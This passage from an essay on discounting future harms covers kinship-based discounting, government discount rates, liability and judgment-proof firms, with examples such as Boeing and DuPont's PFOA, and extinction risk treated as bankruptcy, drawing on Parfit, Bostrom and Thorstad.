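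The idea has an attractive feature that Caney's argument doesn't account for. Mogensen points out that he cares more about his wife than about anyone else without thinking that other people have lower moral status. Someone could likewise care more about her children than about people in 2200 without thinking that being born later lowers anyone's moral status. Her reasons come from her relationships, so people with other relationships will have different reasons.

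Parfit granted that such ties might justify some discounting, but not the standard practice, and he held that they make no difference to grave harms. A father may feed his own child before a stranger's, but he may not poison the stranger's child so that his own can eat better. Broome's *Counting the Cost of Global Warming* (1992) repeats Parfit's remarks with approval.

Mogensen answers with the case of a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Diverting it may be permissible, but the reasons against doing so are much stronger if the one person is your own child, so special ties do matter to the morality of harm. He adds that large choices such as climate policy change who meets whom and so who is born. After a few centuries, there may be no one alive who would have existed if we had chosen differently, and on some accounts we cannot have harmed people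 who would otherwise never have lived. The trolley case shows that a parent has extra reason to protect her child, but not that she has less reason than usual to avoid killing strangers, which was Parfit's worry.

Parfit also objected that a discount rate based on kinship would have to decline over time. Suppose we give strangers a weight of 1 and our children a weight of 10, and the extra 9 halves with each generation. Grandchildren then count for 5.5 and great-grandchildren for 3.25. If generations are thirty years apart, the implied discount rate is about 2% a year at first and 0.7% a year by the fifth generation. It approaches zero as our descendants' weight falls toward 1, which it never drops below. This objection has lost some of its force since governments began to use declining rates, but it still rules out a constant rate.

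Mogensen accepts that kinship links each of us to only some future people, and that the rest do not become less important to us as time passes. He thinks this limit largely disappears in decisions that concern the whole world, because present humanity, as a group, may be partial to its nearer descendants. That may be a reasonable way to think about a climate treaty, but it doesn't apply to a company, which has no descendants. Its shareholders have children, but the people living near its sites are mostly unrelated to the shareholders, and the company has no closer tie to a stranger born in 1960 than to one born in 2060.

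### Investing now and compensating later

Companies rely, explicitly or not, on an argument from opportunity cost. Money spent on preventing a later harm could have earned a return instead, and part of that return could have compensated the victims. The Ramsey rule does not directly answer this argument, because the claim is that we can do better for everybody by waiting.

The argument works for damage to property. Suppose a leak in thirty years will ruin a warehouse that costs $10 million to replace, and preventing the leak would cost $5 million today. The company can put $3.1 million into bonds at 4%, pay the owner $10 million after the leak, and keep the other $1.9 million. The owner gets a new warehouse and perhaps some extra money for her trouble, which the company can easily afford.

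If the leak will kill someone instead, the $3.1 million will still grow to $10 million, but the victim will not be alive to receive it. The money may compensate her family for their loss, but it will not compensate her for losing her life.

A better version of the argument compares lives saved now with lives saved later. If $1 million saves one life today and 4% bonds will turn it into $7.1 million in fifty years, we could wait and save seven people, provided that saving a life still costs $1 million. The price will probably have risen. But even if the argument succeeds, it depends on giving each later life the same weight as a present one. If we discounted the later lives at 4%, the seven would count for about one, and there would be no reason to wait. Opportunity cost can therefore be a reason to wait and help later people, but not a reason to value them less.

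The compensation also has to be paid. Economists often call a change an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they do. A company that saves $5 million on prevention will normally spend it on another project or pay it to shareholders. The $3.1 million fund is then never created, and the people downstream bear the harm without compensation. Even a company that sets the money aside must protect it for thirty years from its own later managers, its creditors and anyone who buys the company.

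Some losses can never be compensated. Parfit noted that benefits such as the enjoyment of beautiful countryside do not earn interest, so if a company destroys a valley, a walker in 2080 loses as much as a walker today. If the harm prevents people from ever being born, as human extinction would, there is no one to compensate. It is also unclear what compensation would restore for people who are born only because the harmful policy went ahead, since they never had a better position to return to.

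The assumed returns may also run out. At 4% a year, $1 million would grow in 500 years to about $330 trillion, well over twice what the world now produces in a year. An analyst who discounts at 4% for five centuries is assuming a return that investors cannot count on.

Opportunity cost still matters. A company that spends $5 million to save a warehouse has wasted money that could have done more good, possibly for the same people. But the argument from opportunity cost is about which kind of help is cheapest, and it applies only to harms that money can repair and that somebody actually pays for.

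### The rates governments use

Official rates are far below corporate ones, although governments have changed them several times and for mixed reasons. In the United States, Circular A-4 tells agencies how to weigh the costs and benefits of regulations. The 2003 version used after-inflation rates of 7% for effects on private investment and 3% for effects on consumption. The Biden administration replaced both with a uniform 2%, according to *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, by EDGI, a network that tracks changes to US environmental data and rules. The revised version also lowered the rate for distant effects, to 1.1% for those in the 2160s.

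*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that the budget office issued the revised circular in November 2023, rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version. Wherever agencies went from a 2% discount rate back to 7%, the present value of a harm a century away fell by more than nine-tenths, although nobody had learned anything new about the people who would suffer it.

According to HM Treasury, before 2003 it based Britain's discount rate on the return that public money would have earned in the private sector. It then adopted a Ramsey rate of 3.5% after inflation, made up of 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for growth (with η, the elasticity of marginal utility, at 1) and 1% for catastrophic risk. The rate fell to 3% after thirty years and 2.5% after seventy-five. From 2018, officials ended their calculations 125 years ahead, which in effect gave anyone living later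 a weight of zero.

Freeman and Groom multiplied growth of 1.5% by an η of 1.25, kept the 0.5% for pure time preference, and subtracted 0.5% because the possibility of economic disaster makes saving more valuable. They rounded the result, 1.875%, to 2% after comparing it with government bonds and practice in other countries, then added 1% because the benefits of most projects rise and fall with the economy. The resulting 3% rate would fall to 2.5% after thirty years and 2.25% after seventy-five. The government adopted the 3% headline rate in its autumn Budget, and the University of York (2026) reported that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part.

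The table shows how much of a harm's value is left after a century, in constant prices. The corporate rates in the last two rows allow for inflation of about 2%.

| Rate | Share of value left after 100 years |
|---|---|
| US, 7% (2003 version, now back in force) | 0.12% |
| US, 3% (the same) | 5.2% |
| US, 2% (2023 version, before its later declines) | 14% |
| UK before the 2026 review | 5.1% |
| Freeman and Groom, ordinary projects | 7.8% |
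| Freeman and Groom, protection against disasters | 34% |
| Average corporate cost of capital, 8.4% | 0.24% |
| Average corporate hurdle rate, 15.7% | 0.0004% |

Experts agree more closely on discount rates than governments do. In a 2018 paper, Drupp, Freeman, Groom and Nesje surveyed more than 200 experts, and over 90% accepted a long-run rate between 1% and 3%. Respondents to Freeman and Groom's survey strongly favored declining rates, and many expected growth in Britain to fall from 1.5% to 1% over the next century. The respondents to such surveys tend to work on discounting, so their agreement may partly reflect shared training.

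Agreement on the total discount rate also hides disagreement about pure time preference. Freeman and Groom give zero and 0.5% as the plausible values and admit that good evidence on what the public wants is scarce. They recommend that officials use one rate and, for projects that affect later generations, also publish the undiscounted costs and benefits in each period so that others can discuss whether the result is fair. This is sensible because the choice between zero and 0.5% should not by itself settle what we owe to people in 2150.

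### What a hurdle rate implies about people

A 15% hurdle rate contains no δ. Managers base it on the cost of capital, an allowance for overhead, a suspicion that colleagues exaggerate their forecasts, or habit. They don't need a view on the worth of a person born in 2050 to set it, and most have probably never considered the question.

How companies use the discount rate matters more than what they believe. Suppose a regulator limits how much a plant may discharge. The company can meet the limit by building a $50 million treatment works or by paying a contractor $7 million a year for thirty years. At 15%, the contractor costs $46 million in present value, so the company hires the contractor. At 4%, the contractor would cost $121 million, so the company would build the works. Either way, the plant discharges the same amount and the same number of people fall ill, at least while the company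 keeps up the payments. The hurdle rate affects only who does the work and when the company pays for it.

Now suppose there is no limit. In thirty years the plant will release a gas that kills 100 people, unless the company spends $100 million on containment today. The directors count each death at $10 million in today's prices, whether or not the company will ever have to pay. A discount rate of 15% is about 12.7% after inflation, which gives the $1 billion harm a present value of $28 million. This is less than the cost of containment, so they do not build it. At Freeman and Groom's 3%, the present value would be $412 million, and they would build it.

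In this second case, the company counted each death in thirty years as one thirty-sixth of a death today. Its directors did not believe that later people matter one thirty-sixth as much, but they made the same decision they would have made if they had, so the outcome for the 100 people was the same. Premise 2 is false as a general statement about discounting, but it is true of a company that uses only its hurdle rate to decide how much harm to prevent.

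The directors might reply that $100 million, invested at 15%, would grow to $6.6 billion in thirty years, enough to save far more than 100 people. If they plan to spend it that way, they have a serious argument, though the 100 people would still have a complaint. If the money is going to shareholders, the directors could have used it to save those lives but don't intend to.

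## Future harms a firm will have to pay for

Premise 3 is that a harm to future people affects a firm's decisions only as a discounted cost that the firm expects to bear. Liability, which many lawyers and economists regard as the cure for externalities, does not always solve this problem. A company that has to pay for all the harm it does has good reason to prevent it, but the directors who discounted at 15% and refused to build the containment would have refused even if they had been certain of paying for all 100 deaths.

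### Why full payment may not be enough

Greenfield and Partnoy turn this into a general argument with four premises:

- A company's decisions today will cause or prevent deaths years from now, and the company and society put the same value on each life, say $10 million.
- The company will pay that sum in full when the deaths occur.
- To decide how much prevention is worth, the company discounts the payment at its cost of capital.
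- Its cost of capital is higher than the rate at which society discounts the future.

If all this is true, the company will spend less on prevention than society would want, even though it expects to pay for all of the harm. Greenfield and Partnoy call this shortfall "the externality of discounted externalities", shortened here to "discount-rate externality".

The word "externality" fits best where a later payment cannot repair the harm, and most of Greenfield and Partnoy's examples are deaths.

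Greenfield and Partnoy's main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner whose crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. They ask what Boeing should have been willing to spend on prevention ten years earlier, if it had known the crashes were coming and expected to pay $10 million for each death. The total would have been $3.46 billion. Its present value was $1.76 billion at 7% (they say $1.7 billion) and $3.13 billion at 1%, their rate for society. A safety measure that cost $2.5 billion would therefore have been worth buying for society but not for Boeing.

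Boeing is an awkward example, though, because the crashes cost the company tens of billions of dollars, far more than $10 million for each life lost. Even a $20 billion loss ten years away is worth $10.2 billion today at a 7% discount rate and $4.7 billion at 15.7%, the average corporate hurdle rate. Both figures are well above the $3.13 billion that society would have spent to save the lives. If Boeing had foreseen the crashes, it would have had good reason to prevent them at almost any corporate discount rate. Some critics say it rushed the design under competitive pressure, which sounds more like failing to look for the danger than discounting it.

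The argument is stronger over longer periods. If the death is fifty years away, a company that discounts at 7% will spend at most about $339,000 today to prevent it, while a society that discounts at 1% would spend up to $6.1 million, eighteen times as much.

Greenfield and Partnoy also compare a mature company with a start-up that discounts at 30%. Each expects to pay $10 million for a death in five years. The present value of that payment is $7.1 million for the mature company and $2.7 million for the start-up, so the start-up will accept the risk for a much smaller profit. Greenfield and Partnoy suggest that this may be why start-ups dominated the early market for rental electric scooters, and they expect companies with high discount rates to supply the riskier products in general.

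Much of a start-up's 30% discount rate, however, reflects the chance that it will fail rather than impatience. Suppose investors would discount its profits at 10% if it were sure to survive, but it has a 15% chance of failing each year (its hazard rate). It then has a 44% chance of lasting five years, and a $10 million bill due at that point, which it will pay only if it survives, is worth $2.8 million today, almost the same as at a flat 30%. Greenfield and Partnoy concede that people hurt by a failed start-up will have no one to sue, but in that case the company does not expect to pay in full, so the example no longer fits their argument.

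### Four remedies

Greenfield and Partnoy's most direct remedy is larger damages. A court could add what they call a "kicker" to make up for the company's discounting. For a death ten years after the decision, society's present value is about $9 million. At 7%, a company will feel a cost of that size today only if it expects to pay almost $18 million. In general

damages = harm × ((1 + company's rate) ÷ (1 + society's rate))^n

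where n is the number of years between the decision and the payment.

Subsidies could also fill the gap. Suppose it costs $6 million today to save a life in ten years. The company values this at $5 million and declines, while society values it at $9 million. In Greenfield and Partnoy's example, the government pays the company $6 million, which leaves society $3 million better off. A company that really expected to pay for the death should need only about $1 million, the difference between the cost and its own valuation. Any such subsidy also gives companies a reason to exaggerate what safety costs.

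A mandate to install the safety measure avoids the problem, because the company must comply whatever its discount rate. Greenfield and Partnoy think the case for mandates is especially strong for climate change, since courts can rarely trace a particular death to a particular company.

Greenfield and Partnoy's last group of remedies concerns boards. A safety committee could adopt a low discount rate for lives, and judges could look harder at boards that never discuss the matter. Delaware courts have already let shareholders sue directors, including Boeing's, for failing to oversee safety. Directors often avoid such discussions because the minutes might come out in a lawsuit, so Greenfield and Partnoy suggest "shield laws" to keep the discussions confidential. That would have a serious drawback, as the DuPont case shows.

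### Which rate fits a liability

Discounting the payment at the company's cost of capital conflicts with ordinary finance theory. Novy-Marx (2013), in *Economic and Financial Approaches to Valuing Pension Liabilities*, calls it a bedrock principle that the discount rate should reflect the risk of the payment. A company that has promised its workers fixed pensions owes them the money whether or not its investments do well, so the right rate is close to the rate on bonds that are almost certain to pay. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, applies the same reasoning to public pensions, arguing that expected investment returns have "essentially nothing to do with proper discounting".

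The leaking site shows why. At a cost of capital of 8.4%, its $10 billion bill in year thirty has a present value of $890 million. If the company invested that sum in its own business, it could expect to have $10 billion by then. But it might end up with half as much, and it would still owe $10 billion. Investors earn more than the government bond rate for taking that risk. To be sure of paying, the company would have to put $3.1 billion into government bonds at 4%. So if it could prevent the leak for $2 billion and refused because of the $890 million figure, it would make its owners about $1.1 billion poorer.

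When a company is certain to pay for a future harm, much of the discount-rate externality is a mistake that its finance department could correct without any new law. Greenfield and Partnoy assume that companies discount these payments at their cost of capital, but no survey has measured how often they do.

Some liabilities should be discounted at more than the risk-free rate. Novy-Marx would discount pensions at a higher rate if they rise with wages, because over long periods wages tend to rise and fall with the stock market. Damages for lost earnings may behave this way too. That might justify a modest premium, but not a discount rate of 15%.

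In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) show how much the choice of discount rate can matter. They used company records disclosed in lawsuits to reconstruct a decision at DuPont. In 1984 its executives learned that PFOA, the Teflon chemical in Roe's example, had entered the water supplies of nearby communities. An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or about $19 million in present value. The executives decided against it, and the company doubled production. DuPont paid or committed about $470 million in 2005 and paid another $670 million in 2017.

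Shapira and Zingales discount the profits from Teflon at 17.1%, because profits are risky. They discount the legal sanctions at 9.8%, the risk-free rate in 1984, because they assume the sanctions do not depend on the state of the economy. At that rate, the sanctions were worth about $100 million in 1984. About two-thirds of that comes from the 2005 payments, which were smaller than the 2017 one but came twelve years earlier. An executive who cared only about shareholders would have built the incinerator if she thought there was more than a 19% chance that DuPont would have to pay.

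If she had applied 17.1% to everything, the sanctions would have been worth about $21 million and the incinerator would have cost about $9 million. She would then have built it only if she thought the chance of sanctions was above about 40%, which is more than twice the risk she would have accepted at the correct rates.

But even at the right discount rate, DuPont had a strong reason to pollute. Shapira and Zingales estimate, on deliberately cautious assumptions, that the harm to the health of 70,000 local people cost $369 million in 1984 dollars. That is almost four times the value of the sanctions, so DuPont did not pay the full cost even after it lost.

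### Which rate fits society

Greenfield and Partnoy's 1% discount rate for society is also open to dispute. They describe it as a government borrowing rate, but one of their footnotes puts that rate at about 5%. The 1% makes more sense as a rate after inflation, in which case the company's 7% should also allow for inflation. Freeman and Groom recommend a social rate close to 2% before any adjustment for risk. With a social rate of 2% and inflation at 2%, the Boeing figures become $2.1 billion for the company and $2.8 billion for society, and the gap between them falls by about half.

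Under the American rules now in force, one of the two official discount rates is 7% after inflation. An official who used it would put a lower value on the 346 lives than Boeing did, and the externality would disappear. Legal scholars Sunstein and Rowell ask whether regulators should discount averted deaths at all. If regulators did not, the externality would be larger. Its size therefore depends on an ethical judgment as well as on corporate finance.

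### Companies that cannot pay

The finance argument assumes that the company will pay. If it might not, a high discount rate can describe the owners' interests quite accurately.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses companies that could cause more harm than they can pay for. A company with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, since it cannot lose more than it has. Under strict liability, where a company is liable for any harm it causes, a company with few assets takes less than the efficient level of care, which minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm.

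One of his examples is an electric utility that has a net worth of $200 million and runs a nuclear plant that could cause $1 billion of harm. Suppose a safety system costs $3 million and would cut the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. The table shows the cost of the system plus the expected loss.

| Who bears the loss | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Society | $20m | $13m |
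| Utility with $200m, strict liability | $4m | $5m |
| Utility with $200m, negligence rule | $4m | $3m |
| Utility with $100m, negligence rule | $2m | $3m |

The system is worth its price to society, but under strict liability the utility would not buy it, because it reduces the utility's own expected loss by only $2 million. Under a negligence rule, the utility pays only if it failed to take due care. If due care includes the system, buying it removes the liability, so the utility buys it. Shavell found that this pattern holds generally, but the negligence rule also fails when the company's assets are small enough, as in the last row.

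Limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested, has the same effect over time. Novy-Marx compares it to an option that lets a company hand over its assets instead of paying its debts in full, which reduces the cost of any promise the company makes. A risky company can also make it harder for injured people to collect by borrowing, because secured lenders usually get paid first.

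Brown and Pennacchi (2015), in *Discounting Pension Liabilities*, say that tests of whether a pension fund has enough money should always use a default-free rate, even if the fund may default. A rate that allows for default gives the pensions' market value. The same distinction applies to the leaking site. Guaranteeing payment to the people downstream would take $3.1 billion in safe bonds, but a promise from a company that may go bankrupt is worth less than that, and its shareholders benefit from the difference.

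### Making companies pay early

Insurance and bonds address both delay and bankruptcy. If a company must insure against a harm that may appear in thirty years, it pays a premium now, and the insurer will owe the money even if the company has failed by then.

Companies with few assets have little reason to buy such cover voluntarily. The utility with $200 million would be paying mostly to cover $800 million of harm that it would never have to bear. Shavell therefore considers making insurance compulsory. An insurer would charge the utility about $20 million without the safety system and $10 million with it, so the utility would install the system. But this works only if the insurer can check whether the system is in place. If the premium is the same either way, the utility gains nothing by being careful and may be less careful than it would be without insurance. Shavell (2005) reaches the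 same conclusion in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*.

An insurance policy that covers this year's conduct, whenever the harm appears, makes the firm pay now for future harm. Under a policy that covers only claims filed this year, the firm will not pay for a harm in year thirty until it is almost due.

Another option is to make companies set money aside and regulate the discount rate they use. American landfill owners must show that they can pay to close their sites. The federal rule (reproduced in J. J. Keller, 2022) lets states allow owners to discount closure costs, but at a rate no higher than the return on essentially risk-free investments after inflation. An engineer must confirm that the estimate is complete, and the closure date must be certain. If closing a site in thirty years will cost $100 million at today's prices, an owner using a 2% rate after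 inflation must provide for $55 million. At the average hurdle rate, the owner would provide for about $2.3 million.

This approach removes the discount-rate externality almost entirely, but landfill closure suits it unusually well because the date, cost and payer are all known. No one could have written such a rule for PFOA in 1984 without knowing what DuPont knew.

Shavell also considers requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets. This would keep out small companies that could afford the expected harm but not the worst case. If a chemical plant causes $100,000 of damage on average but could cause $2 million in a rare accident, a $2 million minimum would force even a careful owner with $500,000 to close.

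### Damages fifty years late

A court sets damages after the harm occurs, so it can increase them without having to forecast the harm. In principle, larger damages can offset any discount rate. The table shows how much a court would have to award for a life valued at $10 million to make a company that discounts at 7% take as much care as society wants.

| Years until the death | Society discounts at 3% | Society discounts at 1% | At 1%, if the company also has a 3% yearly chance of failing |
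|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $15m | $18m | $24m |
| 30 | $31m | $56m | $141m |
| 50 | $67m | $179m | $821m |
| 100 | $451m | $3.2bn | $67bn |

The last column is higher because the company expects to pay only if it survives. With a 3% hazard rate it has a 74% chance of lasting ten years and a 22% chance of lasting fifty.

Suppose the company has $50 billion in assets and its product will kill 346 people. If the deaths are ten years away, an award of about $8.4 billion would give the company as much reason to prevent them as society has, and the company could pay it. If they are fifty years away, the award would have to be $284 billion, but the company has only $50 billion to lose. Even if it expects to lose everything, it would spend only about $370 million today to avoid that loss. Society would spend $2.1 billion to prevent the deaths, and raising the damages would not close the gap.

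Integral Consulting's *Discount Rates Natural Resource Damages and the Public Trust* (2022) explains how claims for damage to natural resources adjust for delay. At 3% a year, 100 units of loss in 1980 count as 346 units in 2022. That may be fair to the public, but it does not take away what the polluter gained by waiting. At the average corporate cost of capital, about 6.3% after inflation, the 100 units would have grown to nearly 1,300. Shapira and Zingales propose redesigning the rules on prejudgment interest, which courts add to an award for the time before judgment. But if the interest starts only when someone falls ill, it leaves out the years between the company's decision and the illness.

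The defendant must also still exist, and someone must be able to prove the case. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish companies that cannot pay from "disappearing defendants", which nobody ever holds to account. If a company has a one-in-four chance of having to pay, a court can make up for those odds by multiplying the award by four, as long as the company has the money. But over fifty years a company may both escape notice and run out of money, and the two problems make each other worse, because the larger award needed to offset the low chance of a lawsuit is harder to collect.

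DuPont had the money to pay damages, but only a series of unlikely events brought it to court. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency offered companies reduced penalties if they reported chemical risks that they should have disclosed earlier. It received 11,000 reports, about four times as many as in the previous fifteen years, so companies had evidently been withholding a lot of information. By the time the news about PFOA came out, DuPont's managers from the 1980s had died, retired or escaped mention in the press.

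Larger awards may even make discovery less likely. Shapira and Zingales warn that heavier sanctions don't reduce a company's incentive to suppress information and may strengthen it. They put more weight on getting information out sooner, for instance by letting insiders sue polluters on the government's behalf. Discounted at 9.8%, a $670 million settlement five years after the 1984 decision would have cost DuPont $420 million in 1984 terms, compared with $31 million for the same sum in 2017. The earlier settlement would have been smaller, because fewer people would have been ill, but it would have come in time to protect some people.

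Shield laws for boardroom discussions would work against this, since Shapira and Zingales could reconstruct DuPont's decision only because lawsuits had made its internal documents public. Such documents also become less useful as the delay grows. Someone who falls ill in 2076 because of a chemical released this year may find that the company has dissolved, its files are gone and the people who made the decision are dead. She may never learn what made her ill, and some harms would leave nobody alive to make a claim.

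Safety rules and compulsory deposits take effect before the harm does, but they depend on what regulators know at the time. The 1976 American law on toxic chemicals exempted substances already in use, including PFOA, and relied on companies to report the dangers of their own products. When DuPont's executives met in 1984, the people drinking the water did not know it contained PFOA.

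## How a company's calculations treat the loss of the whole future

If a company caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue it. Its calculations therefore treat extinction like bankruptcy, in which the owners lose their whole stake in the company and nothing more. Discounting makes the company undervalue the loss even more, but most of the undervaluation would remain without it.

### Extinction as bankruptcy

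Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and has to pay $10 million for every death it causes. The table shows how much it loses as the number of deaths rises.

| Deaths | Harm at $10m a life | Loss to the company |
|---|---|---|
| 346, as in the two Boeing crashes | $3.5bn | $3.5bn |
| 100,000 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 99% of humanity | $81,000 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Everyone | $82,000 trillion | $1 trillion |

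Liability for 100,000 deaths would use up everything the company has, so the next eight billion deaths would add nothing to its losses. This is an extreme case of the problem Shavell described, in which a company cannot pay for all the harm it causes.

If one of the company's products carries a 1% risk of human extinction, the company's expected loss is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so the expected number of deaths is 82 million, a loss of $820 trillion at $10 million per life. The company's expected loss is one 82,000th of that, so it is in effect valuing each life at about $122.

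The $10 million value per life is an American figure. If it is scaled down to average world income, about a seventh of the American level, the expected deaths would still cost nearly 12,000 times what the company stands to lose. The 1% risk is only an assumption, though not an extreme one for a company that builds advanced AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

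A company that looked only at its own value would accept remarkable odds. If a project multiplies the company's value by 1 + g and carries a probability p of extinction, shareholders gain in expectation whenever

(1 − p) × (1 + g) > 1

A project that adds 2% to the company's value passes this test if its extinction risk is below about 1.96%, and one that doubles the company's value passes if its risk is below 50%. The same formula would apply to a project that risked ordinary bankruptcy.

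But unlike a bankruptcy, extinction would kill the shareholders. Someone with $50,000 of shares would gain $1,000 from the project that adds 2%. If her life is valued at $10 million, a 1% risk of losing it costs her $100,000, so she should reject the project out of pure self-interest, and so should the chief executive. Extinction is unusual among externalities because the decision-makers are also victims, whereas the people who make decisions about a leaking site do not drink the water in the town downstream. Net present value still leaves out the decision-makers' lives, so their self-interest offers protection only if somebody in the company looks beyond that calculation.

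The cap on the company's loss does no harm if prevention is cheap. A company that could remove the 1% risk for $1 billion would do so to avoid its own expected loss of $10 billion. If removing the risk cost more than $10 billion, the company would not pay for it, even though society would want it to pay far more than that if necessary.

Most of the usual remedies for this problem fail. Larger damages and deposits are useless if no one is left to collect them. An insurer would never have to pay for extinction, so it would have no reason to charge for the risk or inspect the company's precautions. A rule that applies before the disaster still works, and so in principle does a charge for running the risk. But the correct charge for a 1% risk would be $820 trillion, which no company could pay, so the charge would amount to a ban.

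An existential catastrophe is any permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects, not only extinction. If a small group used a company's technology to seize power permanently, the company might survive and its shares might even rise, so its expected loss from such an event could be zero or negative.

### How much discounting adds

Suppose the company earns the same profit every year forever. If humanity died out in year 50, the owners would lose only the profits due after year 50. The table shows how much of the present value of a constant yearly benefit comes from the years after a given date.

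| Discount rate | After year 5 | After year 50 | After year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 61% | 37% |
| 8.4% | 67% | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 15.7% | 48% | 0.07% | 0.00005% |

Discounted at the average cost of capital, 8.4%, extinction in year 5 would cost the owners about $670 billion of their $1 trillion, and extinction in year 50 would cost them $18 billion. If the value of a life rises as fast as the social discount rate, which is roughly what Freeman and Groom recommend, the deaths are valued at $82,000 trillion at either date. So the cap makes the company's stake 82,000 times too small, and discounting shrinks it by a further factor of 1.5 for extinction in year 5 and 56 for extinction in year 50.

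These figures overstate the effect of discounting for a growing company. If profits rise by 5% a year, about a fifth of the company's value lies beyond year 50, so discounting adds a factor of only five.

Greater patience would therefore make very little difference when a danger may arrive within ten years. If investors discounted the same profits at 1% instead of 8.4%, the company would be worth $8.4 trillion, and the deaths would still cost almost 10,000 times as much.

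The discount rate matters much more to anyone who values human survival for its own sake, not just for the profits it allows. If each year of human civilisation is worth the same amount before discounting, then at a rate of 1%, three-fifths of the total discounted value lies beyond year 50. At 15.7%, almost all of it falls within the careers of people now at work, so a civilisation that ends in 2076 is worth almost as much as one that lasts a million years.

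### Why the loss may exceed the deaths

In 1984, Parfit asked readers to compare a war that kills 99% of humanity with a war that kills everyone, a comparison Thorstad retells in *High risk, low reward*. The first war would be a great tragedy, but Parfit held that the second would be many times worse, even though it would kill only slightly more people. In a shorter account, Thorstad adds that the survivors of the first war could rebuild, and probably would. After the second, nobody would be born, and every project people have handed down, from science to music, would stop.

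The table above contains the company's answer to Parfit, which is that the two wars are equally bad.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, tries to estimate how many lives are at stake. The galactic supercluster that contains the Milky Way has roughly ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, the total would be 10²³ people at any one time, and every second of delay in settling those stars would forgo more than ten trillion lives. (If computers could run human minds, the number would be far higher.)

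Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk of existential catastrophe matters more than developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything we do now could delay their settlement by decades at most. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so someone who wants as many good lives as possible should accept a delay of more than ten million years to reduce the risk by one percentage point.

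Suppose a company faces the same choice, with its whole value depending on a product it is ready to launch, and waiting would remove a 1% risk of extinction. At a discount rate of 8.4% a year, a 45-day delay costs the owners 1% of the company's value, so they would lose by waiting any longer. At 15.7% they would wait 25 days, and at 1% about a year. But owners who counted the 82 million expected deaths would give up the product altogether, even at 15.7%, because it is worth only $1 trillion. The discount rate affects how long the company waits, but it doesn't wait as long as necessary because its owners can lose no more than the company is worth.

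Bostrom's conclusion depends on adding up lives without discounting later ones. He allows that it would still hold with some discounting, but it can't hold with a constant rate of pure time preference. Even at 0.1% a year, the value of a benefit one million years away is divided by a number more than 430 digits long, and settling ten trillion stars would take far longer than a million years.

The philosopher Toby Ord uses a more modest model, which Thorstad sets out. In this model, each century of human life has the same value, and later centuries count for less only because humanity may not reach them. The appropriate discount rate is then humanity's hazard rate, the chance that it dies out in a given period.

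### If the danger never passes

Thorstad uses Ord's model to question how much reducing the risk of extinction is worth. If that risk is r in every century, a population that survives the present century can expect to last 1/r centuries, including that one. At a risk of 20% a century that is five centuries, and at 2% it is fifty.

Suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a tenth. If the risk is 20%, it falls to 18%, which adds two percentage points to the chance of enjoying five centuries, a gain of a tenth of a century. If the risk is 2%, it falls to 1.8%, which adds 0.2 points to the chance of enjoying fifty centuries, also a gain of a tenth of a century. The cut has the same value in both cases, and that value is not astronomical. In this model, a higher risk doesn't make the cut worth more, because survivors face the same risk in every later century, though people who think the danger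 is great usually conclude that reducing it must be worth more.

The result changes if the danger is temporary. Thorstad calculates that if the 20% risk lasts for two centuries and then drops to 0.1% for good, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life. If it drops to 0.01%, the same cut is worth 160 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts for fifty centuries, the cut is worth about a tenth of a century again, because humanity would almost certainly not survive it.

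Thorstad doubts that the danger is temporary. People who think it is high usually blame powerful new technology, and future technology will be more powerful still. Some hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they seldom explain how this would cut the risk a hundredfold. Others expect richer societies to spend more on safety. Thorstad considers this one of the better arguments, but the economic model behind it treats consumption as the source of the danger, while he thinks the source is technology. Colonies on other planets would protect humanity from an asteroid but probably not from a hostile superintelligence.

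This reply has a large gap, which Thorstad acknowledges. He does not discuss whether advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period, for instance by helping a single body manage every other risk. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, written in answer to him, considers this a serious qualification to his argument. For an AI company, it is the main question. If the company's product could make every later century safe, it is worth a great deal to handle this century well and to survive long enough to reach the safer ones.

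Another answer, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, accepts a constant hazard for the sake of argument but disputes its size. Stern allowed 0.1% a year, which the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks was at least ten times too high. At a constant yearly hazard, humanity's expected future in years is one divided by that hazard. The table compares the result with the roughly 40 years the average living person has left. Its first row treats the average corporate cost of capital, after inflation, as if it were humanity's hazard rate.

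| Yearly chance that humanity ends | Expected future | Multiple of a living person's remaining years |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3% (corporate cost of capital) | 16 years | 0.4 |
| 0.22% (equal to 20% a century) | 450 years | 11 |
| 0.1% (Stern) | 1,000 years | 25 |
| 0.01% (Ng) | 10,000 years | 250 |

If Stern and Ng are equally likely to be right, humanity's expected future is 5,500 years, the same as under a constant hazard of about 0.018% a year. That rate is much closer to Ng's than to Stern's. Uncertainty about the right discount rate favours declining rates for the same reason.

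Thorstad's argument therefore seriously undermines Bostrom's numbers, but the future still matters. Even with a 20% risk in every century, if the population stayed constant, future people would live about eleven times as many years in total as people now alive have left. Thorstad also says that some precautions may be worth their cost for the benefit of living people alone.

### Whether extinction wrongs people who are never born

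Many people reject Parfit's verdict for a different reason. A person who never exists misses nothing, and nobody can identify her and say that she would have been better off. On what philosophers call a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Extinction is then bad only because it kills 8.2 billion people. Bostrom accepts that on this view, if nobody alive will live to see other stars, extinction would be a disaster about as large as world poverty or disease.

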